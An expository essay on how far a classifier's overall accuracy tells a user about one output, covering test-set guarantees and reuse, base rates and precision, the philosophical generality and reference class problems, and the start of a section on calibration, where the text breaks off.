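# Calibration and the reliability of individual outputs when an AI classifier is used repeatedly

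## What a classifier's overall accuracy tells its user

A classifier is a machine learning system that assigns each item it receives one label from a fixed set. A spam filter sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam", and a radiology tool sorts scans into "abnormal" and "normal". Engineers may train a classifier on examples for a single task, or they may prompt a general language model to answer with one of the permitted labels. Either way, the same system labels many items, and anyone who later learns the right labels can count how often it was right. A person who receives a single output (one label, for one item, on one occasion) has to decide how far to trust it, and the count over thousands of other items is often most of what she has to go on. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have all studied how much people can learn about one output from such a count.

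Many classifiers give each output a score between 0 and 1. With two labels, the classifier typically computes a score for "abnormal", and a threshold turns that score into a label. At a threshold of 0.5, a scan that scores 0.7 gets a flag and one that scores 0.2 does not. Whoever runs the classifier can move the threshold. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, derive the rule that minimizes the expected loss from decisions. If correct decisions carry no loss, the rule is to flag a scan when the probability that it is abnormal, times the loss from a miss, is at least the probability that it is normal, times the loss from a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag every scan with at least a 10% chance of being abnormal.

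Suppose a hospital runs a classifier over 10,000 scans, and specialists later establish the truth about every one of them.

| | Truly abnormal | Truly normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Cleared | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of scans that are truly abnormal, is 10%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the classifier flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%). Specificity is the share of normal scans that it clears (8,550 of 9,000, or 95%). Lowering the threshold would raise sensitivity and lower specificity, because the classifier would flag more scans of both kinds. Accuracy, the figure users usually see, is the share of all outputs that are correct (9,450 of 10,000, or 94.5%).

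### What a test set guarantees

In ordinary use, the truth about a scan arrives late or never, so developers estimate accuracy beforehand on a test set, a collection of items that people have already labelled correctly. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, defines accuracy as the probability that the classifier correctly labels an item drawn at random from some distribution, meaning which items occur, how often, and with which labels. If the test items are a random sample from that distribution and nobody used them to build the classifier, the success rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy on future items from the same distribution.

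Before anyone draws the test items, the success rate is unlikely to miss the true accuracy by more than a stated margin. That is the guarantee that comes with this estimate. After the draw, Grote and colleagues point out, the sample may be unrepresentative and the estimate misleading. The guarantee is therefore itself about a long run of hypothetical tests, while the hospital has the result of only one.

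The probability shrinks as the test set grows. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates how many items are needed. Each test item is either an error or not, so with a true error rate *e* and *n* items, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*), which is at most √(0.25/*n*). In the worst case, 2,500 items bring one standard deviation down to one percentage point, and a developer who wants about 95% assurance of being within one point needs 10,000. These figures rest on an approximation for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample of any size, and under it the developer needs roughly 15,000 items to guard against a miss in one direction or, by the same formula, about 18,400 for both directions. For a classifier as good as the hospital's, the standard deviation is smaller than in the worst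 case. With an error rate of 5.5% and 10,000 test items, it is about 0.23 points, so a measured accuracy of 94.5% would put the true accuracy somewhere near 94 to 95%. To halve the margin, the developer must collect four times as many items.

All of this assumes that the test set played no part in choosing the classifier. Suppose a developer tests twenty candidates on the same 500 scans, and each has a true accuracy of 94.5% and makes errors independently of the others. By luck alone, the best score will be around 96.4% on average. If the developer picks that candidate and reports its score, the reported accuracy will be nearly two points too high, even though each of the twenty measurements was unbiased. The usual remedy is to split the data, choose the classifier on one part, and test it once on the other. Grote and colleagues note the drawback that items kept back for testing can't help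 to find a better classifier. The same rule applies to a prompted language model, because someone who rewrites the prompt after looking at the test errors has used the test set to choose the classifier.

Reusing a test set distorts accuracy estimates more when each new candidate depends on how the earlier ones scored. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error of the estimates for *k* candidates and *n* test items grows like √(log *k*/*n*) if the developer fixes all the candidates in advance, but can grow like √(*k*/*n*) if the developer adapts them to past results. For 100 candidates and 10,000 items, ignoring constants, these errors are about 2 and 10 percentage points. Hardt and Recht describe a strategy that produces the larger error, in which a developer generates many classifiers that guess at random, keeps those that happen to beat 50% on the test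 set, and combines them by vote. The vote will score above chance on that test set but no better than chance on new items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a method for reusing test data safely, and reports that the only safe practice known until then was to collect a fresh test set each time.

Reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than this theory suggests. Researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that the field had used for years to compare models, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Hardt and Recht observe that the models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, so years of reuse had not spoiled the ranking, but every model lost a substantial amount of accuracy. This is fairly good news for a developer choosing between models, who needs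 the ranking. But a user who wants to know how far to trust an output needs the accuracy itself, and the accuracy measured on the old test set did not carry over even to new images collected in much the same way.

That drop bears on the assumption behind the guarantee, that the items in use come from the same distribution as the items in the test. A hospital can break this assumption by buying a new scanner or by sending the classifier only emergency cases. The guarantee then no longer applies. Accuracy might be better or worse than before, and the user can't tell from the test result that it has changed. Errors in the test set's labels are another problem. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* shows with simulated data that they can make apparent accuracy differ greatly from the truth, and that the size and direction of the bias vary. If the specialists who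 labelled the scans overlooked some abnormalities, a classifier that finds them is marked wrong.

### One classifier on many items, or one item many times

A classifier can be used repeatedly on different inputs or on the same input, and its track record concerns only the first kind of use. A hospital that runs a classifier over 10,000 different scans learns how often it is right across scans of that kind. This share of correct outputs in a repeatable class of uses is the classifier's type reliability, and accuracy is the most familiar measure of it. If the hospital instead submitted one scan 10,000 times, it would learn how stable the label is.

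Hardt and Recht explain that in measurement theory, the study of how to assign numbers to things, "reliability" describes how much repeated measurements of the same object differ under identical conditions, while "validity" concerns whether the procedure captures what it was meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is reliable in this sense. Many purpose-built classifiers are perfectly reliable too, because they always compute the same label from the same input, even if that label is wrong. A language model that picks its words partly at random may label the same scan "abnormal" on 9,700 of 10,000 runs and "normal" on the rest. The 97% measures agreement among the runs, not the chance that the scan is abnormal. Finding out how often labels with that much agreement are correct requires comparing them with the truth over many different scans.

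### What the 94.5% averages over

A radiologist who opens a scan sees either a flag or a clearance, and flags are much less reliable. In the table, 900 of the 1,350 flags are correct (66.7%), compared with 8,550 of the 8,650 clearances (98.8%). The overall accuracy of 94.5% is the average of these two rates, weighted by how often each kind of output occurs (13.5% and 86.5% of the time). Once the radiologist has read the label, the overall accuracy is therefore too high an estimate of the chance that a flag is correct and too low an estimate for a clearance.

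The share of flags that are correct goes by the name of precision in machine learning and positive predictive value in medicine. Hardt and Recht give the formula. Writing *p* for the base rate,

precision = *p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

For the hospital this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. Sensitivity and specificity each look at one column of the table, at the abnormal scans alone or the normal scans alone, so a change in the mix of scans can leave both where they were. Precision mixes the columns, and the base rate sets the proportions. Here is the same classifier, with sensitivity still at 90% and specificity at 95%, on three populations:

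| Base rate | Accuracy | Flags that are correct | Clearances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.0% | 15.4% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 90.5% |

Accuracy barely changes between populations, and it is highest in the population where a flag is least likely to be correct. At a base rate of 1%, a classifier that cleared every scan would be 99% accurate, four percentage points higher than the hospital's classifier.

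Real products show the same pattern. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations by the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes an algorithm cleared by regulators in Europe and the United States. It detects incidental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs found on a scan made for another reason. *ESR Essentials* puts its sensitivity at 94% and its specificity at 95%. At a centre where 3% of patients have such a clot, its accuracy is also 95%, yet 63% of its flags are false alarms. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that between 49.6% and 60.8% of flags for bleeding inside the skull are correct among unselected emergency patients, while more than 94% of clearances are correct at every base rate it considers. It concludes that radiologists have good reason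 to look at flagged scans sooner, but that a flag alone is a poor basis for starting treatment.

A high accuracy figure for clearances warrants the same suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites an emergency department where 99.7% of the software's clearances for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) were correct. Only 4 of the 346 patients had the condition, and the software missed one of them. Clearing all 346 patients without examining them would have been correct 98.8% of the time, so the 99.7% mostly reflects how few patients had the condition.

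Overall accuracy is useful for estimating how many errors a classifier will make over many scans. At 94.5% accuracy, a manager can expect about 550 errors in the next 10,000 scans, if the scans stay the same. But the figure can mislead when applied to a single output, because it averages over flagged and unflagged scans. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan knows which group it belongs to, and the classifier is right about only 66.7% of the scans it flags.

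She usually knows more than that. One flagged scan may have scored 0.99 and another 0.51. One may show a large bright mass, and another a faint smudge at the edge of the image, from a patient of an age that was rare in the test set. She has no reason to think two thirds is the right figure for each scan, just as 94.5% was not right for both flags and clearances. The right figure probably varies, because a hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm and applies the threshold rule well will flag some scans that have only a 10% chance of being abnormal, along with others that are almost certainly abnormal. Whether she can tell these scans apart by their scores depends on how well the scores match observed frequencies, a property called calibration.

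Each further division leaves fewer cases, which makes the estimate less precise. The success rate of the flags rests on 1,350 cases and has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. For a group of 50 similar flags, the margin would be about 13 points. The smallest possible group is the single scan on the screen. Its label is either right or wrong, and philosophers dispute whether a probability between 0 and 1 can apply to it at all. The most specific figure that the evidence can support comes from a group somewhere between the 10,000 scans and the single scan, and the problem is to find out how small that group can be.

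## Can a single output have a reliability of its own?

The margin of error widens as a group of scans gets smaller. In a debate about software that predicts violence, some researchers extended this to a group of one. They imagined a card game that a player wins three times in four and calculated a 95% margin around that figure: 74 to 76% for 10,000 deals, 66 to 82% for 100 deals, and 12 to 99% for a single deal. The statistician Dawid (2018) objects in *On Individual Risk* that the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100%, and that no such interval usefully describes it. The player does know that his chance of winning the next deal is exactly 75%, but he knows it from the make-up of the deck, not from shrinking a sample. A radiologist with a flagged scan would like a similar figure for the classifier's output on that scan.

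Philosophers ran into the same difficulty in the theory of knowledge. In 1979, Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. He counted perception, memory and sound reasoning as reliable processes, and wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization as unreliable ones. If a radiologist believes that a scan is abnormal because the classifier flagged it, then on this view her belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it is reliable.

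Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process must be reliable when we assess a belief. In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and forms the belief that there is a maple near the house. The particular sequence of events from light reaching her eyes to the belief forming happens only once, so only a *type* of process can be right most of the time. But the sequence belongs to an unlimited number of types, including forming a belief by sight, judging a species from a leaf shape, and judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a window pane. People who judge trees through solid obstructions are usually wrong, and Smith is right only because glass is transparent. The problem of deciding which type counts is called the generality problem. Probability theory has a parallel puzzle,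 the reference class problem, about which group's frequency to apply to a single event.

For a classifier, the worry comes to this argument:

1. Reliability is the proportion of correct outputs in a class of uses.
2. Any one output belongs to many classes.
3. These classes have different proportions of correct outputs.
4. Nothing in the data singles out one of the classes.
5. So no single output has a unique reliability.

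The conclusion applies only to reliability. Whether the label is correct depends on whether the scan is abnormal, regardless of the reference class used.

### Must reliability belong to a class?

Someone could reject the argument at the start by saying that a single event can have a probability directly. Dawid distinguishes theories on which a probability is a feature of a group, such as the share of smokers in a population or the limit that the share of heads approaches over endless tosses, from theories on which it is a feature of the individual case. On two of the individual theories, an output could have a reliability of its own.

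A propensity is a tendency of a particular set-up to produce a result. On this reading, a coin about to be tossed has a propensity to land heads even if nobody ever tosses it again. Dawid finds little guidance on how to understand a propensity's numerical value or assess it, except by going back to frequencies. The philosopher David Lewis tied a closely related notion, objective chance, to rational belief. Under his rule, a person who learns only that the chance of an event is 0.6 should believe in it to degree 0.6, but the rule does not help us find out what the chance is.

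Classifiers add a difficulty of their own, because the patient already has the abnormality or lacks it when the classifier labels the scan, whereas a coin in the hand has yet to land. If the classifier always computes the same label from the same scan, the output's propensity to be correct is therefore 0 or 1. A propensity between 0 and 1 has to belong to something larger than the single output, such as the procedure of drawing a patient from those the hospital serves and scanning her. This procedure can be repeated, so its results form a class.

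The other candidate is credence, a person's degree of belief. Dawid describes the standard view of it as the odds at which she would be willing to bet. Two radiologists can hold different credences about the same flag even if neither has miscounted anything. Jonathan Fuller recommends this reading for evidence-based medicine, where doctors apply the results of studies to individual patients, arguing that it avoids some important problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller has misidentified the issue and so has no meaningful solution to it. At the least, a radiologist who adopts this reading still has to decide which credence to hold. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues more generally that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist readings of probability all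 face variants of the problem.

A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 explains how classes become relevant again. Suppose the radiologist thinks the order of right and wrong outputs makes no difference, so that she considers "right, right, wrong" exactly as probable as "wrong, right, right", and likewise for longer series. The outputs are then *exchangeable* for her. Dawid explains that she must then be certain that the proportion of correct outputs will approach a limit, and if she learned that limit, she would have to adopt it as her credence for each single output. So if she knows the group's figure and can't tell the flags apart, she must apply that figure to each one. This no longer holds once she learns something that sets one flag apart, just as a teacher who finds out that Karl is unusually bright stops using the average failure rate for him.

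So reliability doesn't have to be a proportion, since a credence about one output is also a valid probability. But a credence based on the classifier's track record has to come from some set of past outputs, and the rest of the argument applies to the choice of that set.

### One output, many proportions

Philosophers of law discuss the case of a gatecrasher whom the organizers of an event sue on statistical evidence alone. Suppose that 1,000 people watch a match for which the ticket office sold only 10 tickets. Alfred is one of the 1,000, so the probability that he did not pay is 0.99. He also belongs to the supporters' club, whose members get in without paying on 10% of their visits, which gives a probability of 0.1. Inspectors have stopped him on twelve earlier occasions and caught him without a ticket on four, which gives 0.33. All three figures come from accurate counts, but a civil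 court that finds against a defendant whenever the probability exceeds one half would find against Alfred on the first figure and for him on either of the others.

We could combine the classes and ask how often a club member with Alfred's record fails to pay at a match with ten tickets sold, but nobody has that figure, and it can't be calculated from the three figures available. The same problem arises with scans. Suppose the hospital has 200 flags from a portable scanner, of which 160 were correct (80%), and 100 flags for patients under thirty, of which 40 were correct (40%). Twenty flags belong to both groups. The two percentages are consistent with all twenty being correct, or none. The hospital can check the twenty, but if twelve were correct, its estimate of 60% would have a margin of error of more than twenty points either way.

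People often apply a group's figure to an individual without noticing that they have chosen a class. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene and that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, adding that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid notes that the figure apparently came from the website of Myriad Genetics, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes, so an upper limit for a large group was used as one woman's risk.

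Full records don't remove the choice either. Dawid imagines an observer who knows every student's result on every exam except Karl's in Statistics, and who wants to know the risk that Karl will fail it. The observer could use Karl's failure rate on his other exams or the other students' failure rate in Statistics. These rates will usually differ, since the first reflects Karl's ability and the second the difficulty of the exam. Similarly, a hospital with several classifiers could judge the risk of error in one output by how often that classifier errs on other scans or by how often the other classifiers err on the same scan. In principle, such records can be combined when both the students and the exams are exchangeable, but Dawid warns that this takes advanced mathematics and is far from easy.

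Even after someone has chosen a class of outputs, the proportion that are correct depends on the period over which she counts. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, points out that reliabilists rarely specify one. Storm forecasts are right more often now than before modern instruments, and may be right less often if the climate becomes more erratic. Frise distinguishes several possible rules, including one that counts everything a process has produced so far, one that counts only what it produces around the time in question, and one that requires its running record never to fall below the standard, past or future. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 scans a month and gets 97% right for a year, then 85% right in the thirteenth month. It is 96.1% reliable over the whole period and 85% reliable over the latest month. Frise argues that this problem is distinct from the generality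 problem. A philosopher who has settled on "flags from the portable scanner" as the right type must still say whether last year's flags count.

### Too narrow and too broad

In 1985, Richard Feldman described two ways of getting the class wrong, in a passage that Alston (1995) quotes at length in *How to Think about Reliability*. In what Feldman calls the Single Case Problem, the type is so narrow that it has only one member. The type is then completely reliable if that member is a true belief and completely unreliable if it is a false one, so every true belief would count as justified, even a lucky guess. In the No-Distinction Problem, the type is so broad that beliefs of obviously different standing are assigned the same reliability. If "inferring" were the relevant type for every inference, a careful proof and a wild leap would be equally well justified.

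Both problems occur at the hospital. Applying the overall accuracy to every output treats flags and clearances as equally reliable. If someone instead narrows the class until it contains only the scan on the screen, the accuracy is either 100% or 0%, and they can't tell which without knowing whether the scan is abnormal.

Alston thinks the Single Case Problem is easy to answer. A thermometer can be reliable before anyone has used it, and an atlas can be reliable even if nobody ever opens it. Reliability concerns what *would* happen over a suitable range of cases, so a type with only one actual member can still have a reliability somewhere between 0 and 1. He limits the range to the sorts of situations people typically encounter, because a thermometer is not defective just for being one that would give a wrong reading on the sun.

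A single output can take its reliability from a type of output only if the description of the type leaves something free to vary. "Flags on scans with a faint smudge near the edge" meets this condition even if the hospital has seen just one such scan, because other patients could have had a similar smudge. If the type is narrowed to "flags on exactly this scan of exactly this patient", a deterministic classifier would produce the same label in every imagined repetition, and the label would be right every time or wrong every time. Alston has shown that a small class needn't have an extreme reliability, but someone still has to decide which features of the scan to hold fixed and which to let vary.

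### What could single out one class

The argument's fourth premise concerns only the data, and most attempts to solve the generality problem rely on something else. Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be principled, so that philosophers don't pick a type case by case to suit their intuitions. The types it selects must have reliabilities that plausibly match how well justified the beliefs are. And it must not indirectly bring in some other standard of good belief, for instance by taking "belief based on adequate evidence" as a type.

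Alston looks for the answer in psychology. He thinks an object belongs to countless classes, but some matter more than others. You and I both weigh more than ten pounds and existed in the twentieth century, but being human is fundamental to what we are because it is our natural kind. He believes that processes of belief formation have something like natural kinds too. Whenever Smith forms a belief, her mind applies a particular function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that takes inputs to outputs. She may go by leaf shape or by bark, and there is a fact about which she used. The function she used defines the type of process. If there is no such fact, he concedes, reliabilists are helpless.

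Conee and Feldman reply that one event can be an instance of several functions, all of them real. When a pot of water boils at sea level, it undergoes the processes of bringing water to a boil at that pressure, bringing water to a boil at any pressure, and bringing a liquid to a boil. Smith's step from this leaf shape to "maple" is likewise part of a broader disposition to sort trees by leaf shape. Conee and Feldman also consider the most specific function, which covers only beliefs with exactly the same causal history, and find that it makes some foolish beliefs count as justified. Suppose Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he believes nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have that many notches, every belief with this causal history is true.

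Alston's view faces a problem even with a trained classifier, which ought to be its best possible case because engineers can write down the function it computes. If that function defines the type, every output has the same reliability of 94.5%, because the function covers every scan. This is the No-Distinction Problem again. If the type is instead the part of the function that deals with flags, or with high scores, or with smudges near the edge, someone has to choose the part, because all these parts are equally real.

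A rule proposed by Jack Lyons, a later reliabilist, has the same problem. He assigns two episodes of belief formation to one type when they follow the same complete algorithm with the same parameter values. By parameters he means factors that systematically change how the mind processes its input, not the trained weights of a network. A user who believes whatever label appears on her screen goes through the same steps every time, and so does the classifier that produces the label. If she doesn't know which scanner model took the picture, it doesn't change how she forms her belief, so Lyons's rule ignores it, even though it may greatly affect how often the labels are correct.

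James Beebe's rule does take such factors into account. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, explain it in detail. Beebe begins with processes that solve the same information-processing problem, by the same algorithm, in minds with the same basic capacities. He then divides them by whatever is statistically relevant. A factor *F* is relevant within a type *T* if

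P(true belief | *T* and *F*) ≠ P(true belief | *T*).

Good light and a short distance are relevant to recognizing trees by sight, but the day of the week presumably isn't. A type is homogeneous if no relevant factor remains within it, and the type that counts is the broadest homogeneous one that contains the case. This rule sounds exactly right for the hospital. Flags and clearances have different success rates, so the rule puts them in separate types. If flags from the portable scanner do worse than other flags, the rule separates those too, and it stops when further divisions make no difference to the success rate.

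### Why the statistical rule collapses

Dutant and Olsson prove that Beebe's rule, as he states it, either selects no type or makes reliability the same thing as truth. Suppose the rule selects a type *T* for a correct output, and let *T*⁺ be the set of all correct outputs in *T*. The reliability of *T*⁺ is 1. If the reliability of *T* were lower, belonging to *T*⁺ would change the probability of being correct, so it would be a relevant factor and *T* would not be homogeneous. The rule selects only homogeneous types, so the reliability of *T* must be 1. The same reasoning, applied to the set *T*⁻ of incorrect outputs, shows that a type selected for an incorrect output has a reliability of 0.

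The hospital's 1,350 flags divide into 900 correct ones, with a reliability of 1, and 450 false alarms, with a reliability of 0, so the flags are not homogeneous. Neither is any smaller group that contains both kinds. If the rule gives any figure, it gives 100% for every correct flag and 0% for every false alarm. The Single Case Problem therefore returns, even though the rule doesn't require a class with a single member.

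Coarser versions of the rule have the same problem. One version ignores a factor unless it moves the reliability across some threshold, say 0.9. But if *T* is below the threshold and contains correct outputs, *T*⁺ is above it, and if *T* is above the threshold and contains errors, *T*⁻ is below it. Another version ignores a factor unless it changes the reliability by some minimum amount smaller than 0.5. But if the reliability of *T* is *p*, then *T*⁺ changes it by 1 − *p* and *T*⁻ changes it by *p*, and one of these changes is always at least 0.5.

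Wesley Salmon, whose work on the reference class problem was Beebe's starting point, offers a better repair. Salmon allowed only divisions that one can make without reference to the outcome in question. For draws from an urn, this condition allows "every draw that follows a red ball" but not "every draw of a red ball." Beebe left the condition out. If it is added, *T*⁺ is inadmissible and the proof fails.

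Dutant and Olsson still reject the repaired rule. Suppose Smith is very bad at identifying trees and calls anything with fairly large leaves a maple. If she is standing among maples, she will usually be right. "In the vicinity of maple trees" is a relevant factor, and it does not obviously refer to whether her belief is true. The rule therefore places her belief in a reliable type, although she is plainly not justified. They conclude that the rule at best finds the probability that a belief is true in the circumstances, and that this probability is not what makes a belief justified.

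However, the probability that an output is correct is what matters to somebody who has to act on it. If nearly all the scans on a ward are abnormal and a program flags every scan, a doctor who sees a flag would be right to expect an abnormality but wrong to credit the program with any skill. Whether an output is likely to be correct is a separate question from whether the classifier is good at its job, and the case of Smith among the maples is a counterexample only to an answer to the second question.

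But the repaired rule has another weakness as a guide to the probability itself. Beebe requires that no relevant factor *exist*, which is stronger than requiring that nobody know of one. Whether a patient has a tumour depends on facts about her tissue, and a pathologist could describe those facts without mentioning the classifier or its label. If we divide the flags by enough of these facts, each group will be all correct or all incorrect. Salmon's condition excludes the label "correct" but not the facts that make an output correct. Dawid sees the same danger in what he calls "deep" risk, the probability given everything there is to know. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, the probability that a tossed coin lands heads might go to 0 or 1. He suspects that nobody had quite such deep information in mind, and that the probability might settle at some intermediate value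 given only "appropriate" background facts. But he concedes that this is vague, and doubts that it carries over from coins to people.

Dutant and Olsson also show that there may be more than one broadest homogeneous type. Here is their example in terms of scans, with four equally large groups and the share of correct outputs in each:

| | New scanner | Old scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Patient still | 100% | 100% |
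| Patient moving | 100% | 0% |

A picture of a still patient from the new scanner belongs to two homogeneous classes, "patient still" and "new scanner". Neither contains the other, and combining them with the remaining group would destroy their homogeneity, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use. This does less harm than the collapse into truth, because both classes have the same reliability, and a user who wants only that number doesn't need to choose between them. Two overlapping homogeneous classes always have the same reliability if their overlap is itself an admissible class containing some cases, because the overlap must then have the same reliability as each of them.

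In practice, nobody can establish that a class is homogeneous. The hospital can only report that it looked for more relevant factors and found none, and in a class of fifty flags it would miss even factors with quite large effects. The philosopher Oliver Buchholz claims that deep neural networks can overcome some instances of the reference class problem. The claim has some merit, because a network needn't sort scans into classes and count outcomes in each. It can use thousands of features at once and learn about a rare combination from scans that share only some of them, so it may produce a useful estimate for the twenty flags that belonged to two groups. But its estimate still depends on the examples, the design and the training. Two networks with the same overall accuracy can give the same scan quite different scores, and the hospital must then choose between the scores, as it previously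 had to choose between groups.

### Measuring reliability over similar cases

Another proposal keeps Lyons's broad type, "believing what this classifier outputs", but measures its reliability over a restricted range of cases. It restricts the range because practically every image classifier is unreliable over the set of all possible images. Most of these are meaningless static, which the classifier will label anyway. Classifiers can also mislabel realistic images. In one experiment, researchers showed a classifier images of vehicles in unusual positions, and it misclassified 97% of the possible poses. It recognized a motor scooter in an ordinary position with full confidence, but took the same scooter for a parachute when it was doing a wheelie. Yet it would be strange to deny that someone could learn from this classifier that an ordinary photograph shows a scooter.

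The proposal narrows the range of cases in two ways, by content and by input. For an output of "hammer", the relevant cases are those in which the classifier reports a hammer and those in which it misses one. Image classifiers are much better with teapots, cats and hammers than with screens and printers, and an average over all labels would hide the difference. The restriction on input leaves only cases close enough to the actual one. A system that classified faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men and only 65.3% accurate for the group on which it did worst. The cases similar to a photograph of a white man are mostly photographs of other white men, so the output counts as reliable. An output for a woman from the worst-served group does not, although the system and the user's reasoning are the same.

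These restrictions come with two safeguards. First, the classifier's success must not be accidental. Training on many similar faces would make it non-accidental, though the proposal does not yet include a full account of accident. Second, nobody may draw the boundary of the range by looking at where the classifier succeeds. Lyons gives the example of a person who adds whenever she should multiply. She gets 2 × 2 right, so her method would be perfect if the range were "problems of the form 2 × 2". A range that includes neighbouring problems shows that her method is unreliable.

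The rule about content doesn't give the radiologist the number she needs. At the hospital, the range for "abnormal" consists of the 1,350 flags and the 100 misses, and the classifier got 900 of these 1,450 cases right, or 62.1%. For "normal", it got 8,550 of 9,100 right, or 94.0%. These are sensible measures of how well the classifier handles each category. But a radiologist looking at a flag knows that it isn't one of the 100 misses, so her chance of being right to believe it is 900 in 1,350, or 66.7%. The proposal is an account of justified belief, and the classifier's misses may well matter to that, but as an estimate of whether one output is correct, it includes cases she can already exclude.

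To decide which inputs are similar, somebody has to define a distance. One formula from the literature adds up the differences between two inputs, feature by feature, after dividing each by the typical spread of that feature:

distance(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Here *x*ₖ is the value of feature *k*, and MADₖ is its median absolute deviation, the median distance of cases from the feature's median. Suppose the MAD is 12 years for age and 3 mm for spot diameter. The new scan shows a 9 mm spot in a patient of 60. Two earlier scans, one with a 9 mm spot in a patient of 36 and the other with a 15 mm spot in a patient of 60, are each at a distance of 2 from it. If a developer leaves age out of the formula, the distance to the younger patient's scan falls to zero. Both versions of the formula are reasonable, but they give the new scan different neighbours, probably with different success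 rates.

Inputs that look alike but get different labels are a harder case for the idea. Researchers have made a classifier label a picture of a school bus "ostrich" by making barely noticeable changes to it. Pixel by pixel, the altered picture is among the closest neighbours of the original, and the restriction to similar content doesn't exclude it, because "bus" is still the right answer. The wrong label therefore counts against the classifier's correct label for the original, which could look unreliable because an attacker can produce any number of such pictures. Under the proposal, only plausible changes count, so a face may be given a slightly different nose but not a third eye. That restriction seems right, but plausible changes are presumably those that occur in practice, and the proposal was supposed to measure similarity without regard to how people use the classifier.

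A distance based on the features the classifier itself uses would avoid some of this, but it could make a wrong output look reliable. One model labelled a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel "banana". Judged by the features that misled the model, the picture may be close to pictures of real bananas, which the model labels correctly. The same features that caused the mistake would then give the output a high reliability figure. A person comparing the pictures by eye would group the dragonfly with other insects and get a lower figure.

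A developer who wants to sell the classifier has an interest in choosing the measure that yields the highest figures. A rule against drawing boundaries around successes does not stop her from trying ten defensible measures and publishing the best result. A more promising method is to use each measure to find a scan's neighbours, predict from them whether the output is correct, and see which measure predicts best on fresh scans. This does use information about where the classifier succeeds, and a measure with enough freedom could place every correct output next to other correct outputs, as *T*⁺ did in the proof. Testing on fresh scans guards against that, because no one can put a new scan in the class of correct outputs before knowing the answer. But two measures may predict equally well over thousands of scans and still disagree about the one in question, in which case the data do not determine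 which measure to use.

Dutant and Olsson remark that a reliabilist could do without a unique type if all the candidates for a given case were reliable, or all unreliable. Suppose the hospital follows up every scan with at least a 10% chance of being abnormal, and a flagged scan's chance is between 40 and 80% in every sensible class. The radiologist should then follow it up whichever class is right. The choice of class matters when some candidates give a figure above the relevant threshold and others give one below it, as they did for Alfred.

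### One figure for each body of information

Dawid gets further by starting with individual cases instead of groups. He supposes that a forecaster has already assigned a probability to each case, using only a stated body of information, and asks how those probabilities must relate to what happens in groups of cases. In the long run, the average forecast must match the proportion of cases in which the event occurs, both overall and in any subset that someone could select using the same information, without knowing the outcomes still to be predicted.

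This requirement determines the individual probabilities almost completely. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet it, the difference between their forecasts must approach zero as the cases accumulate. Dawid gives a simple example of a tool that sorts offenders into nine risk categories. A forecaster who knows only an offender's category must give everyone in that category the same probability, and meets the requirement only if that probability equals the category's actual rate of reoffending. So when nothing else is known about a person, their probability of reoffending is their category's rate.

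The result concerns an endless series of cases, so it can't settle a disagreement over the hospital's twenty flags. For a given body of information, forecasts that meet the requirement may not exist, and where they do, there is typically no way to compute them. The requirement also doesn't favour one body of information over another. Dawid's imaginary forecaster with a crystal ball, who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right, meets it, and so does a forecaster who has only the nine categories.

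Apart from being correct or incorrect, a flag has no single reliability of its own. It can have one reliability given the label alone and another given the label, the score and the scanner, and in each case long-run frequency determines a single value. A manager who knows only that the classifier flagged a scan should put the chance of an abnormality at about 66.7%. The radiologist also knows that the patient is under thirty and that the scan came from the portable scanner, so the manager's figure no longer applies for her, and she can estimate a better one from twenty past cases.

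## Calibration and the differences it leaves hidden

The manager and the radiologist both got their figures by counting past flags. If the classifier also gives each output a score, that score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. Some classifiers aren't, but a radiologist who sees a flag with a score of 0.67 will probably still take it to mean a 67% chance that the scan is abnormal, and may think counting is unnecessary.

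Write *Y* = 1 for an abnormal scan, *Y* = 0 for a normal one, and *S* for the score that the classifier gives to "abnormal". The classifier is calibrated if, for every value *s* that the score takes,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*.

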